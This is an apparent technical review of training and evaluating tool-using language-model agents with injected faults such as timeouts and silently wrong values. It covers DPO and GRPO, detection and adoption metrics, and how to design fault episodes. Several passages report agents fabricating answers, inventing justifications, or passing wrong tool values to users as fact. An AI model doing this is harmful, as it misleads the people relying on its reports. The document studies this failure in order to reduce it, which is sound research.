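# Training Language-Model Agents with Injected Tool Faults

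## What tool faults are and how agents are trained

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a calculator, a web search engine or a shop's order database. The model calls a tool by including an instruction to run it in the text it produces. Agents book travel, transfer money and edit files, so their mistakes have effects outside the conversation. They also depend on what their tools return, and tools sometimes fail. A server may stop responding, a supplier may rename a field, or a cache may return last month's price in the correct format. Agents cope fairly well when a failure comes with an error message, but they often accept a wrong result that looks normal and pass it to the user as fact.

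Fault injection means causing such failures on purpose. Software engineers have long used it to test how a system handles them. With agents, it means replacing a correct tool return with an error or a wrong value. Some researchers do this to evaluate agents, and some now also do it during training, hoping that a model trained with broken tools will detect and report later faults.

### The agent loop

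Suppose a customer asks an agent for the total price of 12 items at $34 each. The model reads the request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and parameters. It then writes a call to the calculator with the argument 12 × 34. The surrounding program runs the calculator and appends the result, called the *tool return*, to the model's input. The model reads this longer text and writes its next step, which may be another call or a final answer. Here the calculator returns 408, and the agent replies that the order costs $408.

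*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) says that this interleaving of reasoning and tool calls became standard practice after the ReAct method. Kraishan's test agents follow the usual pattern. The model keeps acting on a user's message until it replies without calling a tool, and then the next message arrives. A cap of 15 tool calls prevents the agent from looping indefinitely.

Researchers often describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the hidden state includes the user's real intent, the code behind every tool and the current health of every service. The agent sees none of this directly. It receives observations (the request, the tool descriptions and the tool returns) and chooses actions,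 each consisting of a tool name and its arguments. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from the first message to the final answer. A trajectory that a model generates during reinforcement learning is usually called a *rollout*.

In this model, whether the calculator works is part of the hidden state. The agent has to infer it from what comes back.

### Explicit errors and silent faults

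If the calculator breaks and returns "request timed out", that is an *explicit error*, a fault that is visible in the tool's output. If it returns 480 instead, that is a *silent fault*, a well-formed return whose content is wrong.

The timeout message is evidence that the call failed, so the agent can act on it without doing any arithmetic. It can call the calculator again, look for another tool, or tell the customer that it could not work out the total. The answer 480 does not look wrong, because it is a number of roughly the right size where a number is expected. To find the fault, the agent must compare 480 with something it knows or can find out. It could work out 12 × 34 itself (10 × 34 is 340, 2 × 34 is 68, and together they make 408). It could check only the last digit, which must be 8 because 2 × 4 is 8. It could also run the calculator again, which helps only if the fault was momentary,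 or look for an invoice.

All of these checks take extra work, and some tasks allow fewer of them. For example, a model whose training data ends before last week's election can check a web search result about the election only against a second source, because it has no answer of its own to compare it with.

Published lists of tool faults differ in what they include. Zhou and colleagues simulate six failures at run time: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, malformed output, and a message that a parameter is no longer valid. All six are visible in what the tool returns, either as a message or as broken formatting. Kraishan uses three faults that produce an error string and one silent fault, which keeps the type and shape of the real result but changes a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an element from a list, or replaces a field. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated explicit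 errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% for silent faults.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead groups different faults together and trains agents with "tool noise" that includes failed requests, truncated outputs, misleading outputs and outputs padded with needless detail. This mixture is realistic, but it makes an average score hard to interpret. The score could rise because the agent has learned to retry after an error message, even if it still accepts 480. Truncation alone can be visible, as when a record breaks off mid-word, or invisible, as when a tidy list lacks its last entry.

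Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) brought silent faults to attention in *Tools Fail*. They observed that most methods for recovering from tool errors assumed that a correct call yields a correct result and that failures come with a signal. They split the agent's job into detecting the failure, finding its source, and choosing a way to recover. An explicit error can provide the information needed for all three, but when a fault is silent, the agent has to work out for itself even that a failure occurred.

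Their main experiment used a broken calculator. They generated 300 sums at three levels of difficulty, each with three whole numbers and two operations, and gave five models of the time a wrong result for each sum. They replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so that 408 might become 468, 4,008 or −408. People can catch many such errors because they have a rough idea of what the answer should look like. For example, they can tell that 120 × 131 has five digits and ends in zero without working it out. The models tended to copy the wrong output instead, sometimes with an invented justification, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator at all.

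A one-line warning in the prompt that the tool can err raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%. But when Sun and colleagues mixed in correct results and asked the models only to accept or reject each one, the warned smaller models leaned heavily towards rejection and rejected correct answers too, so part of their apparent vigilance was general suspicion. Any method that makes an agent more alert to faults, including training, runs into the same difficulty.

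The study also added that a wrong return matters only if it makes the task go worse. If the customer had asked whether the order passes a $300 threshold for free delivery, 480 and 408 would lead to the same correct answer.

Newer models still have this weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that 14 newer models carried plausible wrong values into their final answers in 35.5% of affected runs with a code executor and 68.0% with web search.

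### Fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO

The *Tools Fail* experiments changed only the prompt. To change the model itself, researchers studying tool faults mostly use three general-purpose methods of adjusting its weights.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example trajectories. Training raises the probability of each piece of text in the example, given everything before it. An example for the order might show the calculator returning 480, a quick multiplication by hand, and a reply that gives $408 and mentions that the calculator was wrong. SFT is commonly the first stage of a longer process. It shows the model only what to do, so an example of good behaviour contains no signal that answering "$480" would have been a mistake.

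*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, supplies that contrast. Each training item holds two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. For the order, both responses would follow the return of 480; the preferred one corrects the figure and the other repeats it. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score responses and then optimized against its scores. DPO skips that step and minimizes a single loss:

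loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of other response ] )

A log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy during training. If the model starts out identical to the copy, both log-ratios start at zero and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response's log-ratio rises relative to the other's. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

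*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) needs no example answers. It needs a task and a way to score attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems: the model attempts the same question several times, each attempt earns a reward, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group. The comparison yields a number known as the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

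In four rollouts of the order task, the calculator returns 480 every time. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Only the third rollout includes a check.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | $480 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | $408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | $480 | 0 | −0.58 |

The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, here 0.5, which would give +1.5 and −0.5.) Training then makes the text of the third rollout more likely and the text of the others less likely. To keep each update small, the method clips how far a change in probability can count and penalizes drift from a reference model. GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network of similar size to estimate the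 expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a great deal of memory.

When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A multiplication that exposed an error gets the same credit as a polite greeting in the same rollout, so it takes many groups of rollouts to distinguish the useful step.

GRPO gives successes a larger advantage when they are rarer. With rewards of 0 and 1, as in the setting of *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), the advantage depends only on the share q of successful rollouts, and for a success it is √((1 − q)/q). *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a single success would have an advantage of about 7.9. If no rollout succeeds, as when all four agents report $480, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by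 zero, but the advantages are still zero. GRPO can therefore strengthen a habit of checking only if the model already checks sometimes. This is less of a problem for timeouts, since many models retry after one without special training.

The methods also differ in where their training data comes from. SFT uses a fixed set of examples, and DPO usually uses pairs prepared in advance. GRPO uses outputs that the current model generates during training, so an agent needs live tools. Chen and colleagues sample whole trajectories for each task, have a verifier score the result, and compute the advantage with the formula above. If the agent responds to a suspicious 480 with a second call, the environment has to produce a second return, and the agent's later steps depend on it.

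Yang and colleagues adapt all three methods to faulty returns with very small changes. For SFT, they add successful trajectories in which the agent resists a corrupted return. For DPO, they use preference pairs that favor resisting a corrupted return over adopting it. For GRPO, they reward correct answers whether or not the return was corrupted.

### An older idea from robotics

The argument for putting faults into training draws on robotics. Training robots in simulation is cheaper and safer than training them on hardware, but simulators never match reality exactly, so a system that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. *Domain randomization* addresses this mismatch by varying the simulator widely instead of perfecting it. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using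 only simulated images. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position, and number and shape of distracting objects, without trying to make the images realistic. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulated physics, and a robot arm that had learned to push objects only in simulation could also push real ones.

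Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to tool use, substituting noisy text for sensor noise, temporary service errors for faulty motors, and unnecessary tools for clutter on the table. The analogy works well for explicit errors but less well for silent faults. An image of a simulated cube shows where the cube is whatever its texture, so the network can learn to ignore the texture. But if a tool returns 480 when the correct value is 408, the agent can't recover the correct value from that return, however varied its training. At best, it can learn to look elsewhere. Success with randomized simulators is therefore weak evidence that the same method will teach an agent to catch plausible wrong values.

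Experiments still have to answer three questions. The first is how much training improves detection, measured separately for error messages and wrong values. The second is whether the improvement carries over to *held-out faults*, which are types of fault not included in the training. An agent that has seen a thousand timeouts may have learned little more than how timeout messages are worded. The third is how much the training reduces the agent's trust in correct tools. An agent that rejected every return would catch every fault, but it would also reject correct results, such as the calculator's 408.

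## Measuring the agent before training

A baseline measurement records what an agent does with correct and faulty tools before training. Without one, a researcher who sees a trained agent catch the calculator's wrong answer of 480 can't tell whether the training helped or the agent would have caught the error anyway.

The procedure starts with pairs of runs. In the order task, the calculator returns the correct answer, 408, in one run and 480 in the other, while the request, the tools and the model's settings stay the same. The researcher confirms that the agent received the 480, then scores separately whether it treated the number as a problem, changed its plan, finished the task, and told the customer $480. The runs with 408 are just as important, because they show how often the agent distrusts a calculator that works.

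### Confirming that the fault reached the agent

An injected fault has no effect if the agent never makes the call that it targets. An agent that multiplies 12 by 34 without calling the calculator will answer 408 even if the calculator is faulty, so its correct answer doesn't show that it resisted the fault. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) assigned corrupted tool results to 248 runs of mathematics agents. They excluded 27 runs in which the agent never called the affected tool, leaving 221 in which the corruption reached the agent.

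How often a fault fires depends on its type. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts fired in 99% of trials and silent corruption in 97%, because either could affect whichever tool call came next. Missing-tool faults fired in only 71% of trials and renamed-parameter faults in 74%, because they could fire only when the agent called one particular tool.

A fault can also fire and change nothing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents on real files and databases, and one of their faults truncated a tool's output. In 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, there was nothing to cut, for example because the database had returned a single row. They included these runs in their totals, along with 118 where the fault never fired, so their agents probably look slightly more robust than they are.

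Leaving out runs in which the fault never occurred solves this problem but creates a smaller one, because the agent's choices determine which runs remain. If training taught an agent to avoid the calculator, it would encounter fewer faults, and the remaining runs might involve harder sums. It therefore helps to report the share of runs in which the fault occurred before and after training.

### What to score

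| Measure | Runs included | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Every tool return is correct | The final answer is right |
| Detection rate | A return is faulty | The agent treats the return as a problem |
| False-distrust rate | The return is correct | The agent treats the return as wrong |
| Change of plan | A return is faulty | The next action uses a different tool or different arguments |
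| Recovery rate | A return is faulty | The agent still completes the task |
| Adoption rate | A corrupted value reached the agent | That value appears in the final answer |
| Override rate | As for adoption, but only items the model answers correctly without the tool | The corrupted value appears in the final answer |

A single run can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose the agent writes that 480 looks too high, repeats the same calculation, receives 408 and reports $408. It has detected the fault and recovered, but it hasn't changed its plan, because its next action was identical to the failed one. If it repeats the calculation without comment, it recovers without visibly detecting the fault. If it remarks that 480 looks odd but still quotes $480 to the customer, it has detected the fault and adopted the wrong value.

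Recovery needs the most care, because researchers define it differently. Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the simulated environment ends in exactly the state the same model reached in a separate fault-free run. Kaynar and colleagues compare the final answer with a known correct one and accept any valid workaround. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also grade the final answer, but they corrupt at most one call per run, so an agent can get the true value by repeating the call. A recovery rate means little unless the reader knows whether the fault persists when the agent tries again.

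### Why task success hides detection

Most agent benchmarks report the share of tasks completed. When tools fail, this measure doesn't distinguish between failures that have very different consequences for the user. Kaynar and colleagues sorted 2,100 runs with injected faults into correct answers, fabrications (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value) and honest failures (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result). DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates (67.6% and 62.9%), but Haiku fabricated an answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

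The type of fault also affects how agents fail. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents completed only 6.6% of the tasks, the lowest rate for any fault in the study, but they failed honestly in 78.1% of the runs, which is often the best available outcome. When a tool returned truncated data, they completed 39.5% of the tasks and fabricated an answer in 38.3%. Measuring only task success would miss this fabrication and make the refused file look like the bigger problem.

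Kraishan found that agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they treated the faulty return as a problem, and in 55.7% of the trials in which they didn't. This comparison pools different faults, so it doesn't prove that detection is useless. Agents often miss silent corruption but tend to reach the right end state anyway, while they nearly always notice a missing tool but often can't work around it. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. When Kraishan also controlled for the model, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

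The definition of recovery also contributes to this result. Kraishan judges recovery by comparing the state of the environment, but a wrong value that an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing that state. An agent that placed the order correctly and then wrongly told the customer it cost $480 would count as having recovered.

### How often agents notice faults

Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose file systems, trading accounts and travel services run as working code. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families each supplied one reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it acts, and one ordinary model. Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silently corrupted value. The fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.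 Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 remained after Kraishan removed those in which the fault was never triggered.

The explicit errors require different next steps (retrying, finding another tool, or rewriting the call), but agents detected them at rates within half a percentage point of one another, close to the overall 91.3%. This suggests that agents mostly respond to the presence of an error message. Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with silent faults, but also in 26.8% of trials with no fault.

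These rates depend on a judgement about language. Kraishan used a language model as the judge and showed it one tool call, its return and the agent's next message, without revealing whether there was a fault. To check the judge, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand. The two sets of labels agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that had both. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

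kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was .69, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 55% of the trials. This level of agreement is good enough to support a 32-point gap between explicit errors and silent faults, but a gain of a few points after training could come from the judge. A finer scheme, which separated agents that acknowledged an anomaly from those that explained it away, reached only .47, and Kraishan based no claims on it. Kaynar and colleagues similarly found that two language-model judges agreed at a kappa of .58 when they classified an agent's behaviour, but at .91 when they compared its final answer with the truth. Detection rates are therefore less reliable than measures based on answers. They also miss any agent that notices a fault and says nothing.

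Agents also vary from run to run. With no fault in either run, the same model on the same task reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, and for three of the six models the figure was 41.7%. Recovery rates of 59.6% after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after silent corruption are therefore within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. A researcher who expected each faulty run to match a single fault-free run would have concluded that all four faults did serious damage.

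The reasoning models illustrate why separate scores are useful. They treated 9.3 percentage points fewer faults as problems than their non-reasoning siblings did, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery didn't differ significantly, so a single success score would not have shown either difference. The result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from only three pairs of models, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text that never ran.

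It makes sense to test what a prompt can do before training an agent. Kraishan added one line asking the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.5 points for its reasoning version, but neither change was statistically significant. Detection of silent faults fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' one-line warning helped much more, but their models were working on a single arithmetic problem, while Kraishan's had to notice the anomaly in the middle of a longer plan.

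Other prompts have worked better. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting tool results with further tool calls, the rate at which the models adopted wrong values from a code executor fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy barely dropped when the tool worked. Training should have to beat the best available prompt, because prompting costs far less than training.

### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

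When Sun and colleagues warned smaller models that a tool could err, part of the models' apparent vigilance was general suspicion. Signal-detection theory separates such suspicion from the ability to tell correct tool outputs from wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a language model's decision about whether to act. On a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost identical balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, including when it shouldn't have.

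The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence and that the observer responds when the evidence passes a threshold. For tool faults, the evidence is how wrong a return appears to the agent. Faulty returns should appear more wrong on average than correct ones, though the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, two observed rates are enough to estimate them:

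d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

The hit rate is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false-distrust rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Kraishan doesn't report d′, but the published rates allow the calculation:

| Return | Treated as a problem | z | d′ |
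|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| Silent fault | 58.8% | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| No fault | 26.8% | −0.62 | – |

By this estimate, agents distinguish explicit errors from normal returns more than twice as well as they distinguish silent faults. The 58.8% detection rate looks less impressive given the 26.8%.

Suppose that training raises the detection of silent faults from 58.8% to 75%, but also raises false alarms from 26.8% to about 43%. Then d′ is still 0.84, while the criterion has moved from 0.20 to −0.25. The agent has become more suspicious but no better at recognizing faults, which the detection rate alone would not show.

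The d′ values are approximate, mainly because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The simulated environments produce their own errors, such as failed logins and insufficient balances. Kraishan excluded fault-free trials in which the examined call returned one of these errors, 90% of which agents correctly acknowledged. But a genuine error earlier in a run could still affect what the agent wrote later, so some of the remaining "false alarms" may be reasonable reactions to real problems. If so, the true d′ values are higher. The judge also looked at the midpoint of fault-free runs, while most injected faults occurred earlier.

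The estimate of d′ for silent faults is also statistically uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 17.8% to 36.5%, and d′ falls from 1.15 to 0.57 across that range. The calculation pools six models whose thresholds may differ. A researcher with a single agent to train can avoid the pooling and choose tasks in which the tools produce no errors of their own.

### How often wrong values reach the answer

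Detection rates describe how an agent reacts to a tool's return, but users see only the final answer. Yang and colleagues measured adoption in 14 models with three tools. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. For the sub-agent, a second language model that summarizes documents on request, they replaced one main claim in each summary, for example by writing that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. For the code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2, sometimes also reversing the sign.

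Adoption alone doesn't show that an agent relies too heavily on its tools, since a model that can't answer a question by itself has little to go on but its search results. The override rate therefore counts only questions that the model can answer by itself. Yang and colleagues asked each question three times without tools and included it if at least two answers were correct.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
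|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For search and the sub-agent, the override rate is well below the adoption rate, so some of the adoption is due to missing knowledge. For the code executor, the two rates are almost equal. The models could do most of the arithmetic but still abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time.

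The averages hide large differences. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of wrong values from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search, so a baseline measured with one tool is a poor guide to another. GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet they adopted the corrupted output over their own correct answers in 49% to 60% of cases. Adoption also depended on the kind of corruption. When the wrong search answer belonged to a different question (such as "11" for the German chancellor), average adoption fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. In arithmetic, models adopted wrong values more often when the sign was unchanged. A baseline should therefore record how plausible each wrong value is, since faults that are harder to spot can make the same agent look much worse.

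The wrong value also has to come through a real tool call. Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same corrupted outputs as information from the user. The rate at which the models adopted wrong arithmetic results fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, while the rate for search hardly changed. Access to the tool also differed between the two conditions, so presentation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher who tested the arithmetic agent by pasting wrong results into a prompt would have found almost no problem.

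Four frontier models did better than the average of the 14 in a smaller search test, but not by enough to remove the concern. It used 90 of the 418 questions:

| Model | Runs in which the wrong value arrived | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

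These figures are too imprecise to rank the models. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The smaller test also asked each question only once without tools, so it counted lucky guesses as knowledge, which probably raises the override rate. The exposure column shows why the earlier check matters. Among runs in which the wrong value arrived, Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher adoption rate than Grok, but if Yang and colleagues had divided by all 90 questions, its rate would have been about 36%, well below Grok's 48.9%.

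The baseline should include both detection and adoption, because neither can be inferred from the other. An agent may overlook a wrong value that its answer never uses, and some of the models questioned a returned value in their reasoning but passed it on anyway.

### How many trials a baseline needs

Small samples mislead most when measuring false distrust, because researchers hope this rate is close to zero. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems. With correct tools, both models answered every graded problem correctly. With corrupted tool results and no verification step, accuracy fell to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When a prompt made them reconsider before submitting, both models reached 100%, though in 11 of 55 runs the agent had merely repeated the call and received the true value. When agents could choose whether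 to use a verifier, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

To see whether verification made the agents too suspicious, the researchers counted how often an agent flagged a correct return as wrong. With the optional verifiers, no model did so in its 31 clean trials, but the true rate could still be well above zero. If it were 9.2%, an agent would get through 31 independent trials without a false rejection 5% of the time. A quick approximation of this upper limit, for zero events in n trials, is 3/n, which gives 9.7% here. With mandatory reconsideration, each model rejected one correct return in 31, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The data can't show whether reconsideration made false rejections more likely. They also don't include a rate for agents with no verification step, which a baseline for training would need.

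By the same approximation, showing that the false-distrust rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials with no false rejections. Running that many is worthwhile because, when faults are rare, even a low false-distrust rate can produce more wrong rejections than caught faults.

Those trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same few tasks are not. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that flags defective runs by agents extracting data from datasheets. The detector raised no false flags in 207 sound runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 1.4%. But many of the runs concerned the same claims, and counting by claim raises the limit to about 11%, the same as for 26 independent trials.

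Kraishan's data show the same effect. The estimate that agents detect 58.8% of silent faults comes from 374 trials. If those trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 10 points wide. Because they cover only 24 tasks, the interval is more than 25 points wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%, which is roughly as precise as 57 independent trials. For the same money, a researcher would learn more by adding tasks than by repeating the old ones.

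### Replaying the same faults after training

The agent should face exactly the same faults after training as it did before. If the calculator returned 480 in the baseline and −408 afterwards, the second fault would be easier to spot, and the detection rate might rise even if the agent had learned nothing.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a testing tool that runs an agent with its real tools and records every return. It then runs the agent again on the recorded returns, with one of them altered. A developer can change the agent and replay the same fault to see whether the failure disappears. Mazumder and Lia tested ordinary software fixes this way, and the results varied by fault. A wrapper that automatically repeats failed calls raised Llama 3.3 70B's passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. It didn't help with outdated data, where the model passed 4 times before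 and 3 after. The wrapper works outside the model, so the gain on timeouts doesn't mean the model itself got better at handling them. Anyone measuring the effect of training should use the same wrappers before and after training.

Identical faults also let the researcher compare results more efficiently, by matching each task with itself and counting only the tasks whose outcome changed. In the mathematics experiment, mandatory reconsideration changed eight of Haiku's 28 matched outcomes from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result at least that lopsided would occur with probability 0.0078. Sonnet had five changes, also all improvements, but the corresponding probability is 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

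Even with replay, the model may behave differently each time. In one of Mazumder and Lia's experiments, Llama with no fix passed 1 of 10 scenarios in which a tool returned an answer to the wrong question. In another, again with no fix, it passed 3. So a gain of two scenarios after training would be weak evidence that the training helped.

A recording also can't cover everything that a trained agent might do. If the agent now responds to 480 by searching for an invoice, the recording has no result for that call. AgentCheck sends new calls to the live tools, whose answers may have changed since the baseline. Yang and colleagues instead keep the corruption the same even when the agent takes a different route. Each search question always has the same wrong answer, and each arithmetic problem always has the same distorting factor, however many calls the agent makes. The test tasks must still stay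 out of the training data, or an agent could pass by remembering that the order costs $408.

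## Building training episodes that contain faults

A training episode needs a task, a set of tools, a plan for what goes wrong, and a way to score the agent's response. To build one from the order task, a researcher must choose the kind of fault, the call it affects, how long it lasts, and how far the wrong value is from the true one. The researcher must also decide what a good agent would do next, which is often the hardest choice because it depends on what the agent could have found out.

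### Which fault

NoisyAgent, a training method from Chen and colleagues, uses four kinds of tool noise that call for different responses. An agent should usually retry a failed request, fetch the rest of an incomplete output, and check a misleading output against another source. A redundant output contains the right answer along with unneeded detail, so the agent should just use the answer. Rewarding the agent for objecting to redundant outputs would teach it to distrust correct results.

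*TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists seven errors that models make when calling tools and that are easy to confuse with tool faults. The model may make too few calls, repeat calls needlessly, invent a function name, invent an argument name, give an argument the wrong type, give it the wrong value, or format the call invalidly. In one example, a user asked for jokes about food and GPT-3.5 requested jokes about the workplace. A tool that returned workplace jokes would be working correctly, and the agent would need to fix its request. Kokane and colleagues tried to keep tool faults out of their benchmark by using deterministic environments and running each call several times to reduce the effect of server problems.

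A mistake by the agent and a fault in the tool can produce the same error message. When asked for horror films released between 1970 and 2020, one model in the benchmark used the argument "releasestart" where the tool expected "startyear". In Kraishan's renamed-parameter fault, the agent can use the documented name and still receive an unknown-argument error. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to compare its call with the tool's description. If the two differ, the agent made the mistake, and if they match, the tool has probably changed. A training set with only one of these cases could teach the agent to attribute every such error to the same cause.

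### Which call, and for how long

For faults that affect a single tool, Kraishan chooses a tool from the task's reference solution, so that the agent is likely to call it.

The timing of faults also needs care. In Kraishan's setup, a fault becomes due once the number of steps reaches half the number of user messages, rounded down. Agents often make several calls per message, so the faults came early. The median fault fired at step 3, and 42.1% fired at step 1 or 2, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls. An early wrong value can spread through the rest of the plan, but the agent also has more chances to see something that contradicts it. A late one may reach the user before the agent sees any contradiction. Training only on early faults would give the agent little practice with late ones.

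A fault can last for one call or persist. Kraishan's faults occur once, Chen and colleagues alter a random subset of returns, and Yang and colleagues distort every successful run of the code executor in the same way for a given problem. If the calculator returns 480 once and 408 afterwards, an agent can solve the task by making every call twice. If it returns 480 every time, repeating the call makes the wrong answer look better supported. An agent should practise with both kinds of fault, since a network glitch usually passes but an outdated cache may return the same wrong price all day.

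How many of the episodes should contain a fault is a separate choice, which depends on the training method.

### Faults written by rule or by a language model

A rule is a short program that alters what the tool returns, such as Kraishan's rule of moving a number by 20 to 60 percent. Rules take little compute, are repeatable, and let the researcher control the size of the error precisely. Because the researcher knows the exact wrong value, a program can check whether it appears in the final answer. But a rule changes numbers without regard to what they mean. Raising every number in a hotel booking by 30 percent would change the year 2026 to 2634, and the agent could catch the fault without looking at the price.

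Prose is harder to corrupt by rule, because a wrong claim has to fit the sentences around it. For web search, Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches by choosing the wrong answers in advance and having a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, do the rewriting. If no search result mentioned the answer, the model added the wrong value to the most relevant one. They required each altered return to contain the wrong answer and no detectable form of the right one. They also removed the right answer from web addresses, because an address containing the current chancellor's name would contradict an article about his predecessor. They stored the edited returns so that repeating a query produced the same text.

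This design keeps much of the control of a rule, because the language model supplies only the wording. Chen and colleagues also inject noise with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The more freedom a model has, the harder it is to know exactly what is wrong with each tool return, or whether it contains a fault at all.

Scoring prose is also less certain than scoring arithmetic, where a program can compare numbers. Yang and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether an agent had adopted a false claim. It agreed with the human majority on 98.5% of 200 search runs and 94.4% of 126 judgements about summaries. Models adopted wrong values more often in search than in arithmetic, but the tools and tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't show that faults written by a language model are harder to resist.

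### How large the error should be

The code-executor test shows how a simple rule can vary the size of an error and its visibility separately. Yang and colleagues draw a number p for each problem and compute a factor:

r = 1 + p/100

They then multiply or divide the true value by r, and either keep its sign or reverse it. For a true value of 120 and p = 20, r is 1.2 and there are four possible results:

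| | Sign kept | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 144 | −144 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 100 | −100 |

Dividing by 1.2 lowers the value by 16.7%, while multiplying raises it by 20%. The two errors are equal as ratios, though not as percentages. (In the order task, 480 in place of 408 corresponds to a p of about 17.6.)

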